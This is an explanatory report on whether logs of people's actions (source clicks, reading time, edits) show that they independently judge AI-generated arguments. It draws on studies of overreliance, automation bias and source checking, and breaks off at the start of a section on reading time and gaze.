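# Process traces of independent evaluation in AI-assisted reasoning tasks

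## What process traces are and what they would have to show

A process trace is a record of what a person did while reaching a judgment. When the person is judging an argument or answer from an AI system, the trace may include the sources they opened, the time they spent on each passage, what they said aloud while reading, their changes to a draft, or their answers before and after a pause. Researchers and software designers collect such records mostly to learn whether people think for themselves or accept the system's output without evaluating it. Psychologists have studied decisions through eye movements and spoken thoughts for decades. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, define the data as time-dependent observations made before the decision, and treat them as proxies for mental processes that nobody can observe.

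### One session and its log

In an invented case, a council officer asks an AI whether her town should extend a lower speed limit to more streets. The AI argues that injuries fell by 18% in the year after the town lowered the limit on its main roads, that no other traffic rule changed that year, that the lower limit therefore caused the fall, and that extending it will prevent more injuries. It cites the county's road-safety report. The causal step is flawed, because page four of that report shows that injuries fell about as much in neighbouring towns that kept the old limit.

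The software asks the officer for her own view before it shows the argument, and she answers "unsure". It then locks the accept button for twenty seconds. She reads for a minute and a half, scrolls back to the causal step and mutters, "was that just us?" She opens the report, finds the 18% figure on its first page, stays there for forty seconds and returns. She changes "will prevent" to "should prevent" in the AI's draft memo, then accepts.

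The log of her session records a first answer, a delay, several reading times, a backward scroll, a spoken remark, an opened source and an edit. That is about as much as a designer could want, yet she still accepted a bad argument. She doubted the right step, but she checked a figure that was never in dispute and was reassured. A colleague might read the same text once, see within thirty seconds that a change need not have caused the fall that followed it, and reject the argument, leaving almost nothing in the log.

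### Sound, unsound, and telling them apart

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are all true. Most arguments that people request from an AI, including the one about speed limits, are not deductive, so this report uses "sound" more broadly. An argument is sound in this sense if its premises are true and support the conclusion as strongly as claimed. For a factual question, a sound item is a correct answer.

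Judging an argument differs from judging a factual answer, and the difference matters because so much of the evidence comes from factual questions. A reader who knows the fact can reject a wrong answer, but an unsound argument may have a true conclusion. For example, lower speed limits may well prevent injuries, and a reader who already believes so can accept the officer's argument without weighing it.

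Independent evaluation means judging the AI's argument or answer on its merits, so that the verdict would change if the argument were flawed. This is hard to measure because a person gives one verdict on one version of an argument, and no log records the verdict they would have given on another version. Researchers therefore compare, across many items, how often a person accepts sound arguments with how often they accept unsound ones. The difference is the person's discrimination. It is 60 points for someone who accepts 90% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones, and zero for someone who accepts 70% of both, however long they spend on them.

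General scepticism is a lower willingness to accept anything from the AI, sound or unsound. It lowers both acceptance rates and can leave the difference between them unchanged. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in research on misinformation. In survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, measures such as fact-checking and media literacy tips also made people warier of accurate information.

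Overreliance is accepting wrong AI output, and underreliance is rejecting correct AI output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and adopted a definition of appropriate reliance that requires a person to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Some popular measures can't show this because they ignore whether the AI was right. The agreement fraction measures how often people's final answers match the AI's, and the switch fraction measures how often people change their first answer after seeing the AI's. Even a correct final answer that matches the AI's doesn't prove that the person relied on it, since they might have given the same answer alone.

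Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the distinction into a calculation. Their reliance level is the probability that a person follows the AI in cases where the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own. They compare the person's average payoff, B, with the payoffs of two ideal decision-makers. One is free to follow the AI as often as is best and earns R. The other must follow it exactly as often as the real person did, but picks the best cases for doing so, and earns Rᵐ. With Δ for the most that combining human and AI could add over the better of the two alone:

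- reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ, the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom overall;
- discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ, the cost of following it in the wrong cases.

An interface that makes people warier can reduce reliance loss without changing discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues also use "overreliance" to mean an overall level of reliance above the ideal, so a person can accept some wrong answers without overrelying in their sense. More commonly, the term means accepting an individual wrong answer.

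### Why anyone wants traces

If discrimination is what matters, researchers could measure it directly and ignore the log, but only where someone knows whether each argument was sound. In ordinary use, nobody has marked which arguments are sound.

Where flaws are rare, even a complete answer key does not help much. Suppose a person reads 100 AI arguments of which 5 are flawed, and suppose their true rate of accepting flawed ones is 60%. If the five verdicts are independent, the observed rate has a standard error of

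√(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) ≈ 0.22,

or about 22 percentage points. The person will accept all five about 8 times in 100, and one or none about 9 times in 100, with no change in how they judge. The 95 sound arguments give a much firmer figure, with an error of about 4 points at a true rate of 80%, but discrimination is a difference between two rates and takes on the error of the worse one. To bring the error on flawed items down to 5 points, the person would have to judge 96 of them, which at this flaw rate means reading more than 1,900 arguments. Pooling readers gives a better average. It gives a designer little information about the one reader at the screen, and five flawed arguments are still only five: if one of them has a glaring error, every reader's score moves with it.

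Traces, by contrast, exist for all 100 arguments, and recording them takes no answer key. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) starts from the difference between paper tests, which keep only the final response, and digital tests, which log every action as the person works. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that outcomes cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance, and that nobody can build a tailored outcome measure for every task people bring to a chatbot. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cautiously treats the trace as a sign of the judgment's quality, suggesting that little verification combined with high reliance may signal overreliance even where the usual measures show no problem.

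The other way around the shortage is to plant errors, called seeded flaws, so that detection can be scored against a known answer. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) do this in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, using a workplace test that their institute is developing for sale. They insert the errors by code after the model has replied, because the model refused their instruction to state a falsehood. Each checking task contains few errors, so observed detection rates of 0 or 100% are common, and they advise estimating a person's ability across several tasks.

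Planting many flaws produces better data but makes the task less like the real one. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people checking identity documents, found that participants were worse at telling matches from mismatches when mismatches were rare than when the two were equally common. The effect was small, but it suggests that a laboratory study in which half the items are flawed could overstate how well people would do in an office where one in twenty is. A high proportion of false items may also make participants more sceptical by itself, a possibility that *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, raises about studies of misinformation.

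### From doubt to decision

A trace can only be a sign of something that happens between reading and verdict. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people who encounter false AI statements while working on another task. It separates scepticism (recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking), verification (checking it against other sources) and reliance (letting it affect the decision), and distinguishes attempted from successful verification. The sequence is therefore doubt, check, detection and decision. "Doubt" is a safer word than "scepticism" for the first step because Blanchard and colleagues mean suspicion of a particular response, whereas general scepticism lowers acceptance of everything.

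Any one of these steps can easily happen without the others. A person may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without having found an error. The council officer doubted the answer and checked it but did not detect an error.

Most studies examine only reliance, the end of the chain. The review's table marks all 18 of its studies as examining reliance, six as examining verification, two as examining scepticism, and none as examining both scepticism and verification. Researchers typically try to raise people's doubt with a warning or a highlighted phrase, record whether reliance fell, and infer from a fall that doubt rose. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that behavioural traces such as source consultation and answer revision may give a more direct view of scepticism and verification. That is a fair reason to collect traces, but it does not imply that people who leave more of them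 judge better.

The chain needs one change for arguments. A reader can check a claimed fact against other sources, but can find a bad inference just by rereading or thinking of a counterexample. The log then contains no verification check, even though the reader detected the error. With this change, the common traces fit the chain roughly as follows.

| Trace | Nearest link | What else could leave the same trace |
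|---|---|---|
| Opening a source | Check, as an attempt | Curiosity; confirming a detail nobody disputes |
| Dwell time on a passage | Doubt or check | Slow reading, hard wording, a ringing phone |
| Slowing on flawed items | Doubt, perhaps detection | Flawed items that are longer or more confusing |
| Thoughts spoken aloud | Doubt or detection | Remarks that the person makes only because someone asked them to talk |
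| Written reason | Detection, if it names the flaw | A justification composed after the verdict |
| Edit to a draft | Decision; detection too, if it removes the flaw | Changes of style |
| First answer followed by a revised one | Decision | Deference to the AI |

A forced pause does not belong in the table, because the designer imposes it and its presence in the log gives no information about the reader. Only what the reader does during or after the pause can count as evidence of independent evaluation.

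Software can record the traces near the start of the chain without an answer key. Scoring the traces closer to detection requires someone who knows the flaw. A researcher can credit the words "that doesn't follow" only after working out whether the conclusion follows, and can measure slowing on flawed items only after sorting them from the sound ones. Traces are attractive because they are easy to collect, but this is true mainly of the ones furthest from good judgment.

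### Totals and sequences

Part of the ambiguity comes from how an analyst summarizes the log. Zhi and Lee, in *Combining Structured Tasks and Behavioral Logs for Measuring AI’s Impact on Cognition*, place log measures along a range from aggregated to segmented. At the aggregated end, a single number summarizes the whole task, such as total time, number of clicks or the share of AI suggestions the person accepted. More segmented measures count events within a phase, such as documents opened before and after the person starts writing, and the next level uses blocks of events. At the segmented end, the analyst keeps single events in order.

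The officer's session looks diligent in total, since she spent about three minutes on it and opened one source. The segmented trace shows that she returned to the causal step, opened the report, stayed on page one, changed a verb and accepted. A reader who knows that page four matters can see that the check failed because she never went past page one.

Zhi and Lee found that most measures in the studies they describe are highly aggregated, and they give good reasons for using finer ones. Extra time on a task can mean absorption or distraction, and splitting the time by activity helps to separate reading from idling. A person who opens few documents while writing may have settled into the AI's framing, or may have read everything carefully beforehand. Counting the documents opened before and during writing separately helps to distinguish these cases. However, finer measures complicate the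 analysis and create many more chances to find spurious correlations.

Dividing a log into behaviours does not establish what the person was thinking. Goldhammer and Zehner (2017), in *What to make of and how to interpret process data*, explain how analysts infer thought from behaviour in computer-based tests. The log records a click on "next" and a time stamp. From these the analyst identifies a behaviour, such as answering faster than some threshold, and then infers a mental state, that the test-taker has stopped trying. Goldhammer and Zehner argue that this inference needs evidence, just as the interpretation of a test score does. If very fast answers come from people who have stopped trying, those answers should be right about as often as chance, and there should be fewer of them when the test has consequences. Similarly, if opening a source or a long dwell time indicates independent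 evaluation, people who show that behaviour should be better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones than people who do not.

### Equal gaps, unequal scores

A result can easily seem to confirm that prediction when it does not. The figures below are invented. High-trace readers open sources and take their time, while low-trace readers do little of either.

| | High-trace readers | Low-trace readers |
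|---|---|---|
| Accept sound arguments | 80% | 90% |
| Accept unsound arguments | 60% | 70% |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| Correct verdicts when 80% of items are flawed | 48% | 42% |
| Correct verdicts when 50% are flawed | 60% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts when 5% are flawed | 78% | 87% |

The high-trace readers accept both sound and flawed arguments ten points less often than the low-trace readers, so the gap between their two acceptance rates is no wider. On a test where 80% of the items are flawed, they still score higher, with 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48% against 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42%. A researcher who ran only that test could report that checking sources raises accuracy by six points. Someone who rejected every argument unread would score 80% on it and beat both groups. If only 5% of the items were flawed, the high-trace readers would score nine points lower than the low-trace readers,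 with the same habits. The problem is most severe in a test that counts only caught errors. Peh and colleagues point out that such a test rewards suspicion, and they put true but surprising statements next to the planted errors so that needless corrections count too.

Scepticism may still be the right policy. Signal detection theory, a framework that separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from the threshold for acting, has a formula for when it is. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who supervise AI. As Peh and colleagues give the formula, a person should treat an item as flawed once the evidence for a flaw, expressed as a likelihood ratio, exceeds

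β\* = [Pr(sound) / Pr(flawed)] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a needless rejection) / (value of a caught flaw + cost of a missed one)].

With equal stakes on both sides, the threshold is 19 when 5% of items are flawed and 0.25 when 80% are. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly concludes that a tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. But a person can set a threshold from the AI's track record and the stakes without reading any arguments, so a change in threshold is not evidence of independent evaluation. Such a change may not show in overall performance at all, which is the theme of *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026).

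The theory's own measure of discrimination, d′, does not always agree with the gap in points. It is z(share of flawed items rejected) − z(share of sound items rejected), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the invented readers, d′ is 0.59 in the high-trace group and 0.76 in the low-trace group, so the low-trace readers discriminate better by this measure even though the gaps are equal. The two measures can disagree because equal gaps in points can be different distances on the normal curve, where 10% and 20% are farther apart than 30% and 40%. If a trace goes with better discrimination on only one of these scales, that is weak evidence for the trace.

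If a process trace reflects independent evaluation, people's acceptance of unsound arguments should fall by more than their acceptance of sound ones when they open more sources, read for longer, voice more objections or edit more heavily. Testing this requires acceptance rates for both kinds of argument, so a study that reports only how many flawed items people accepted is not enough. Even if the gap between the two rates widens, the reason may be that people who showed more of these behaviours already knew more about the subject.

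## Source clicks and other checks

A verification check is a logged act of consulting evidence beyond the AI's own statement. The council officer made one when she opened the county's road-safety report. Of all the actions in her log, this looks most like independent evaluation, because someone who consults the evidence is no longer just taking the AI's word. She still accepted a flawed argument after checking, as did many participants in the experiments on checking.

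### Recording and scoring a check

Most software records a check as a click on a link, with the address and the time. The click shows that a page opened, but not that anyone read it. Some researchers accept even weaker evidence, counting a check when the mouse pointer rests on a citation long enough to display its address. Others ask participants to install a browser extension that saves their search results.

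In simulated control rooms, researchers often cover each reading until the participant clicks on it, then hide it again seconds later. This records almost every time a participant consults a reading. But clicking takes more effort than glancing, so people may look less, or more deliberately, than they would at an open display.

All these methods miss checks that happen elsewhere, such as looking something up on a phone, asking a colleague or remembering a relevant fact. Many experimenters therefore supply the sources and ask participants to use no others, which makes the task less like ordinary work.

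The crudest way to score the log is to ask whether the person made any check at all. A count of checks carries more information, but it depends on how many links the designer put on the screen, and a person who reopens one page five times may score five. The most demanding score starts from an analysis of the task. Someone works out which pieces of evidence a person would have to see in order to confirm or refute the AI's output, and then calculates

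share of necessary checks = necessary pieces of evidence opened / all necessary pieces of evidence.

Opening anything else adds nothing. The officer made one check, but her share of necessary checks depends on how finely the analyst divides the evidence. She scores 100% if the county's report is a single item, because she opened it, but zero if the necessary item is page four, which she never reached. The finer division describes her session better, but only an analyst who already knows where the argument fails could have set it up.

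### Clicks on sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest figures on source clicks and AI answers. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight questions each, from a set of 12, with answers from a fictitious chatbot named Theta. Each question had two possible answers. One asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, and another asked whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers had tried 32 questions on a pilot group and kept those that fewer than half of the group got right, so that participants would have a reason to consult Theta.

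Each participant saw eight answers from Theta, one for each combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Four of the answers therefore had links, and two of those four were wrong. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, 33 did so on one task, 18 on two, 23 on three and 45 on all four.

Kim and colleagues compared the 318 tasks in which someone opened a source with the 914 in which links were available but nobody opened one. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered correctly when Theta was wrong had rejected Theta's answer. Acceptance rates can therefore be calculated from the published accuracy rates.

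| | Source opened | Links shown, none opened | No links shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 81.7% | 74.8% | 72.7% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 63.0% | 75.8% | 80.5% |
| Gap | 18.7 points | −1.0 points | −7.8 points |
| Mean time on task | 2.11 min | 1.08 min | 1.02 min |

When people opened a source, they accepted right answers about 19 points more often than wrong ones, but when they did not, they accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. General scepticism cannot explain this, because people accepted right answers more often after a click. Discrimination measured by d′ shows the same pattern, at 0.57 for tasks with a click and −0.03 for tasks without. The values without a click are negative because the researchers picked questions that most people guess wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

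The tasks with a click and the tasks without came largely from different people, so the 20-point difference in discrimination between them does not establish that opening a source has an effect of that size. The 45 participants who clicked every time completed 180 of the 318 tasks with a click, and the 189 who never clicked completed 756 of the other 914. Habitual clickers may have been more careful or better informed, which would have helped them even without opening a source.

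*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such a disposition. The researchers built a questionnaire on how critically people use AI. High scorers verified AI output more often and in more ways, and were also more accurate in a fact-checking task with a chatbot. If one disposition produces both the checks and the accuracy, the two will be correlated even where the checks don't improve accuracy.

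Participants may also have doubted an answer before they opened a source. In the Theta experiment, they rated the quality of its justification at 4.58 on a seven-point scale when they had opened a source and 5.08 when they had not. The difference was larger for wrong answers (4.08 against 4.87) than for right ones (5.04 against 5.29). Reading the sources may have lowered their ratings, or participants who already thought poorly of the justification may have been more likely to open a source. In the second case, some of them were already close to rejecting the answer when they clicked.

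One comparison in the experiment, between answers with and without links, supports a causal claim because the researchers, not the participants, decided which answers had links. Among answers without an explanation, links raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. The changes were smaller among answers with an explanation, where acceptance of right answers rose from 78.2% to 79.9% and acceptance of wrong ones fell from 82.8% to 76.9%. Averaged over both groups, links raised acceptance of right answers relative to wrong ones by about 12 points.

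The 12-point effect comes from offering sources, but people opened one on only 26% of the tasks that offered any. If clicks accounted for the whole effect, each click would have had to widen the gap by about 46 points (12 / 0.26). Without links, the people who clicked would then have accepted about 95% of the wrong answers, which is odd for the participants most inclined to check. The estimate is rough, but links evidently influenced people who never opened them. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had answered against Theta when it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag".

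Checking also took time. Tasks with a click lasted 2.11 minutes on average, about twice as long as tasks where people ignored the links. Even if clicking caused the whole difference in how often people accepted wrong answers, a person would have to check about eight wrong answers to avoid one error, which would take about eight extra minutes. They would also spend time checking right answers, since they can't know beforehand which answers are wrong. Some of the extra time probably went on resolving contradictions, since 45 participants wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when the sources disagreed with it.

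### Bad sources

The links in the Theta experiment came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Kim and colleagues checked them and found that they led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so a reader who wanted Brazil's population could find it. Clicking would have helped little if the sources had been invented or irrelevant, and the researchers suggest that such sources might even do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

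An experiment with irrelevant citations supports that worry. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one per answer or five per answer. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the software took the links at random from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with random citations more than answers with none, but less than answers with relevant citations.

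Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%, even though hovering the mouse over a citation to display its address counted as a check. People with five citations were more likely to check than people with one, which is a good reason not to compare raw counts between interfaces. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as support for a philosophical account of trust as the absence of monitoring, in which a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch over the repair. The finding fits the idea that checking is a sign of doubt. It can't show whether the doubt was justified, because the researchers did not score the answers as right or wrong, and people who hover over citations might also trust good answers less.

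Searching the web can leave people worse off than not checking at all. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (*Nature*, 2024), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked people to judge news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first. Across five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. It also raised belief in true articles from low-quality publishers, while the evidence for true articles from mainstream publishers was inconsistent.

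In digital traces from a browser extension, the effect appeared mainly among people whose search engines returned low-quality results, which helps explain it. A false story can circulate before any reliable outlet has examined it, so a search turns up little except other sites repeating it. Aslett and colleagues call this gap in reliable coverage a data void.

The *Nature* experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of clickers with non-clickers, because the researchers assigned who would search. But they don't refute that comparison, because the tasks differed. Participants in the Theta experiment chose among three links that nearly always led to sound information about settled facts, while the searchers in the *Nature* experiments had to find their own evidence about recent and contested claims. A log that records only "consulted an outside source" would not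 distinguish the two groups. Checking an AI argument about a local speed limit is probably closer to the second task, since a search for "18% fewer injuries" is likely to find the council's own press release and a newspaper that copied it.

### Looking but not seeing

Even with good sources, people who opened one in the Theta experiment still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. They may have skimmed past the relevant line, or read it and accepted Theta's answer anyway, and a click log can't distinguish the two.

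Two older experiments with a simulated control room come closer to doing so. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. The operator supervises five subsystems, among them oxygen and cabin pressure. When a part fails, an alarm comes on, an automated aid proposes a diagnosis, and the operator must order the right repair. To check the diagnosis, the operator clicks on tanks, flow meters and history graphs, each of which shows its data for ten seconds.

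Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which checks an operator would need to make for each fault. The simplest faults required two readings, and others required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two test interventions in the system, because two different faults could produce the same readings. The main score was the share of these checks that the operator completed before sending a repair order.

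In the first experiment, 42 engineering students worked with one of three versions of the aid and another 14 worked without it. All had a long training session on an earlier day. The researchers told the aided groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check every diagnosis. Over three 40-minute blocks, the aided groups completed 93.5% of the necessary checks on average. This share did not fall over time, although they gradually stopped making checks that were useful but not essential. They completed a slightly smaller share of the necessary checks for the hardest faults (91.1%) than for the easiest (97.6%).

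The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Without the aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. Only seven of those 18 students had left out a necessary check. The other 11 had opened all the data they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

The share of necessary checks that students made did not differ significantly between those who caught the error and those who missed it, but their timing did. Students who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had in earlier blocks, while students who missed it kept to their usual pace. The null result for checks is weak evidence because nearly everyone made nearly all of them, which left the score little room to vary. In a population where about six people in ten never open a source, as in the Theta experiment, the same score might separate good judges from bad ones quite well.

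The second experiment examined what happens when someone opens all the right data and still makes a mistake. It used 88 other engineering students and only the most automated version of the aid. Every session ended with a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones, and half of the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered a questionnaire about which data they had opened and what the data had shown.

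This time 11 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped at least one necessary check and five had skipped none. Three of those five said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, although their screens showed a much lower reading. A fourth could not recall how two readings he had opened related to each other. Only one of the 11 knew the data contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary data.

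Manzey and colleagues conclude that people make this error in three ways. Some never open the evidence that would have corrected them. Some open it without taking it in, which they call "looking-but-not-seeing". Others take it in but discount it because it contradicts the aid. Only the first group leaves a gap in the log, since the other two leave the same record of checks as someone who judged well.

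The evidence for looking without seeing is suggestive but thin, because it rests on four people and a recall test. A student might have read the true nitrogen flow, decided to trust the aid, and a minute later misremembered the reading in a way that fitted the decision. The timing data from the first experiment make this less likely as a general explanation, because someone who notices a contradiction and weighs it should slow down, and the students who erred did not. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reported the second experiment two years earlier, so it is not a replication. It does cite earlier studies with the same kind of task in which up to half of the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary data.

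Students who met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session were much less likely to accept the last wrong one (2 of 44, against 9 of 44 among the rest). In the groups with longer sessions, they also completed more of the necessary checks (97.4% against 92.0%). The researchers assigned the early failure at random, so it probably caused both improvements. But it might have made students read more attentively as well as click more, so the experiment doesn't show how much the additional clicks contributed.

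AutoCAMS is a better model of judging arguments than a quiz in one respect, because a diagnosis is an inference from data and students had to compare readings to check it. But the task was much more clear-cut than judging most arguments. Students knew from training which data mattered, and the data conclusively contradicted the wrong diagnosis. Readers of arguments seldom have either advantage, so they can go wrong in more ways after opening a source.

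### Prescriptions and job applicants

The strongest sign that checking can go with telling good advice from bad comes from medicine. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) draws on an experiment in which 120 medical students near the end of their degree prescribed drugs for invented patients on a simulated hospital system. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. In some cases the software correctly flagged it. In others it failed to flag the dangerous drug and wrongly flagged a safe one, and in the rest there were no alerts.

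A drug reference built into the system contained the information to settle every case. The researchers had explained how to use it, and told students that they "should always double check" with it, as Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, record in an earlier report on the same experiment. Students nevertheless opened the relevant entry for only about half of the false alarms. The published error rates give these figures for how often they followed an alert and left the drug out:

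| | Opened the drug's entry | Did not open it |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct alerts | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| Followed false alerts | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Gap | 46.6 points | 8.2 points |

This is close to what independent evaluation should produce. Students accepted correct alerts at nearly the same rate whether or not they checked, but accepted false ones far less often when they did. Lyell and colleagues think the relation is very likely causal. They may be right, since the entries contained the answer and students had few other ways of finding it. But students chose when to look, and those who did may have been more conscientious or already suspicious of the alert. Students who checked also still accepted false alerts 45.9% of the time, which is high given that they had just opened an entry that contradicted the alert.

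Students in the experiment also tended to check the drugs that the software flagged and let the others through. With no alert software, they opened the entry for the dangerous drug in 47.1% of cases. When the software was running but failed to flag that drug, they opened it in 15.4%. Each student worked under both conditions, so differences between students cannot explain the drop. Readers of an AI argument could easily check the same way, opening each source that the AI cites without asking what it left out. The officer's argument cited only the county's report, which happened to contain the damaging evidence. If the figures for neighbouring towns had been in another document, a reader could have checked every citation and found nothing wrong.

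Attempts to increase checking had less encouraging results in a study of hiring decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to use an AI dashboard to choose the five best of ten applicants for one job, and then for another. For each job, the researchers had made the dashboard overrate two applicants and underrate one. The front page showed the ratings and a few keywords from each applicant's CV, so participants had to open the pages on individual applicants to find the errors.

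The number of detail pages participants visited correlated with the number of suitable applicants they chose, at 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. Everyone had to choose exactly five applicants, so nobody could raise their score just by trusting all the dashboard's ratings less.

Some participants had received a warning that such systems make mistakes. In the first task they visited about 15 detail pages, against 8 in the control group. Their choices were not significantly better in either task, but the study was too small to show that the correlation of 0.49 was spurious. Even if that correlation were wholly causal, visiting seven more pages would add only about a quarter of a suitable applicant, given how much both measures varied. The warned group chose 0.29 more suitable applicants than the control group for the first job and 0.07 fewer for the second. With about 30 people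 in each group, both results are compatible with no effect and with a gain of a quarter of an applicant.

The warned participants did rate their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.72 for those who weren't warned. Part of this difference may come from the questions themselves, because two of the four asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had checked the dashboard's assessments. If the rest is real, prompting people to check may increase clicks and confidence without any visible gain in judgment.

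### Which check, and how many

In the hiring study, use of the pages where the errors were visible correlated with good choices at between 0.28 and 0.49, depending on the measure and the task. Use of the deepest level of material, transcripts of a chatbot's interviews with the applicants, correlated with good choices at only 0.12 to 0.23. Kupfer and colleagues counted both as signs of intensive verification. Participants who went as far as the transcripts may have been the most diligent, but the transcripts did not show the errors.

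In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) observed ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluating unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to read vertically, staying on the site and working down the page. They often relied on features that anyone can fake, such as an official-looking logo or a respectable domain name. The fact-checkers read laterally, leaving the site after a quick scan and opening new browser tabs to find what others said about the organisation behind it. They reached better-founded conclusions in much less time.

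In one task, participants compared the websites of two organisations of American children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body, and the American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites look professional and cite research. Someone could read every article on the College's site, follow its internal links and still not learn who runs it. Their log would show long reading times and many pages opened, whereas a fact-checker's log might show one short visit and two searches. Any score that rewards the amount of activity would rank the first log higher, even though the fact-checker used the better method.

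The groups were small and differed in much besides their reading habits, so the study does not prove that lateral reading caused the better verdicts. The result is compatible with the *Nature* experiments, in which searching the web increased belief in false news, if the two groups of people searched differently. Fact-checkers look up who is making a claim and what independent sources say about them. Many ordinary searchers look up the claim itself, and Aslett and colleagues found that people who entered an article's own headline or web address got more unreliable results.

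This suggests that recording the kind of check a person made is more informative than counting checks. An analyst can record whether the person stayed within the sources the AI supplied or went outside them, and whether they searched only for the AI's claim or for something that could have counted against it. For example, the officer might have searched for "lower speed limit 18% fewer injuries" or for "road injuries neighbouring towns same year". Each would count as one search, but only the second could have exposed the flaw. An analyst can see that from the query without knowing what the search returned.

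### When no source settles it

In all these experiments, participants could have settled the question by finding the right fact, whether a population figure, a flow reading or a drug entry. An argument may contain some steps that can be checked this way and others that no document can settle. The officer's argument divides as follows.

| Step | What would check it |
|---|---|
| Injuries fell by 18% after the limit changed | Page one of the county's report |
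| No other traffic rule changed that year | The council's records |
| The lower limit caused the fall | Page four, on towns that kept the old limit |
| Other streets would respond as the main roads did | No document, since nobody has tried it |

For the last step, she would have to think about the streets themselves. If cars on them already travel below the proposed limit, or if most injuries there happen in car parks, the main roads are a poor guide. Such facts help, but she has to think of the objection before she knows which ones to look for.

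An excellent source may support an AI's conclusion without supporting its argument. Suppose the officer had found a careful review of many towns which concluded that lower limits prevent injuries. She would have good reason to believe the AI's conclusion but no better reason to accept its argument, which still infers a cause from a single fall in one town. A log would record that she had consulted a relevant, high-quality, independent source. If she judged the argument sound because of that source, she would be accepting the reasoning only because she had checked the conclusion.

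Some flaws can be detected without outside evidence. In the Theta experiment, three of the 12 explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put the share of South America's people who live in Brazil at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a self-contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one, but they did not open significantly more sources or take significantly longer when the explanation contradicted itself. At least some of them had apparently compared two sentences on the same screen, a check that the log records only through the verdict.

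The comparison is limited because it rests on three questions that may have differed from the others in further ways. None of Theta's right answers came with a contradiction, so we can't tell whether people who noticed one also became warier of sound answers. People also still accepted an answer about 70% of the time when its own explanation refuted it. But this comparison is the experiment's closest test of how people judge an argument, and here they judged better with no measurable increase in checking.

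A researcher could still score checks on arguments by the share of necessary checks made, using a list of steps like the one above. Two people should draw up the list independently, because what counts as necessary is partly a matter of opinion, and a good reader may find a flaw that neither of them thought of. The officer would score one out of three on the steps that have a document, for opening page one, and her colleague, who rejected the argument without opening anything, would score zero.

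## Reading time, response time and gaze

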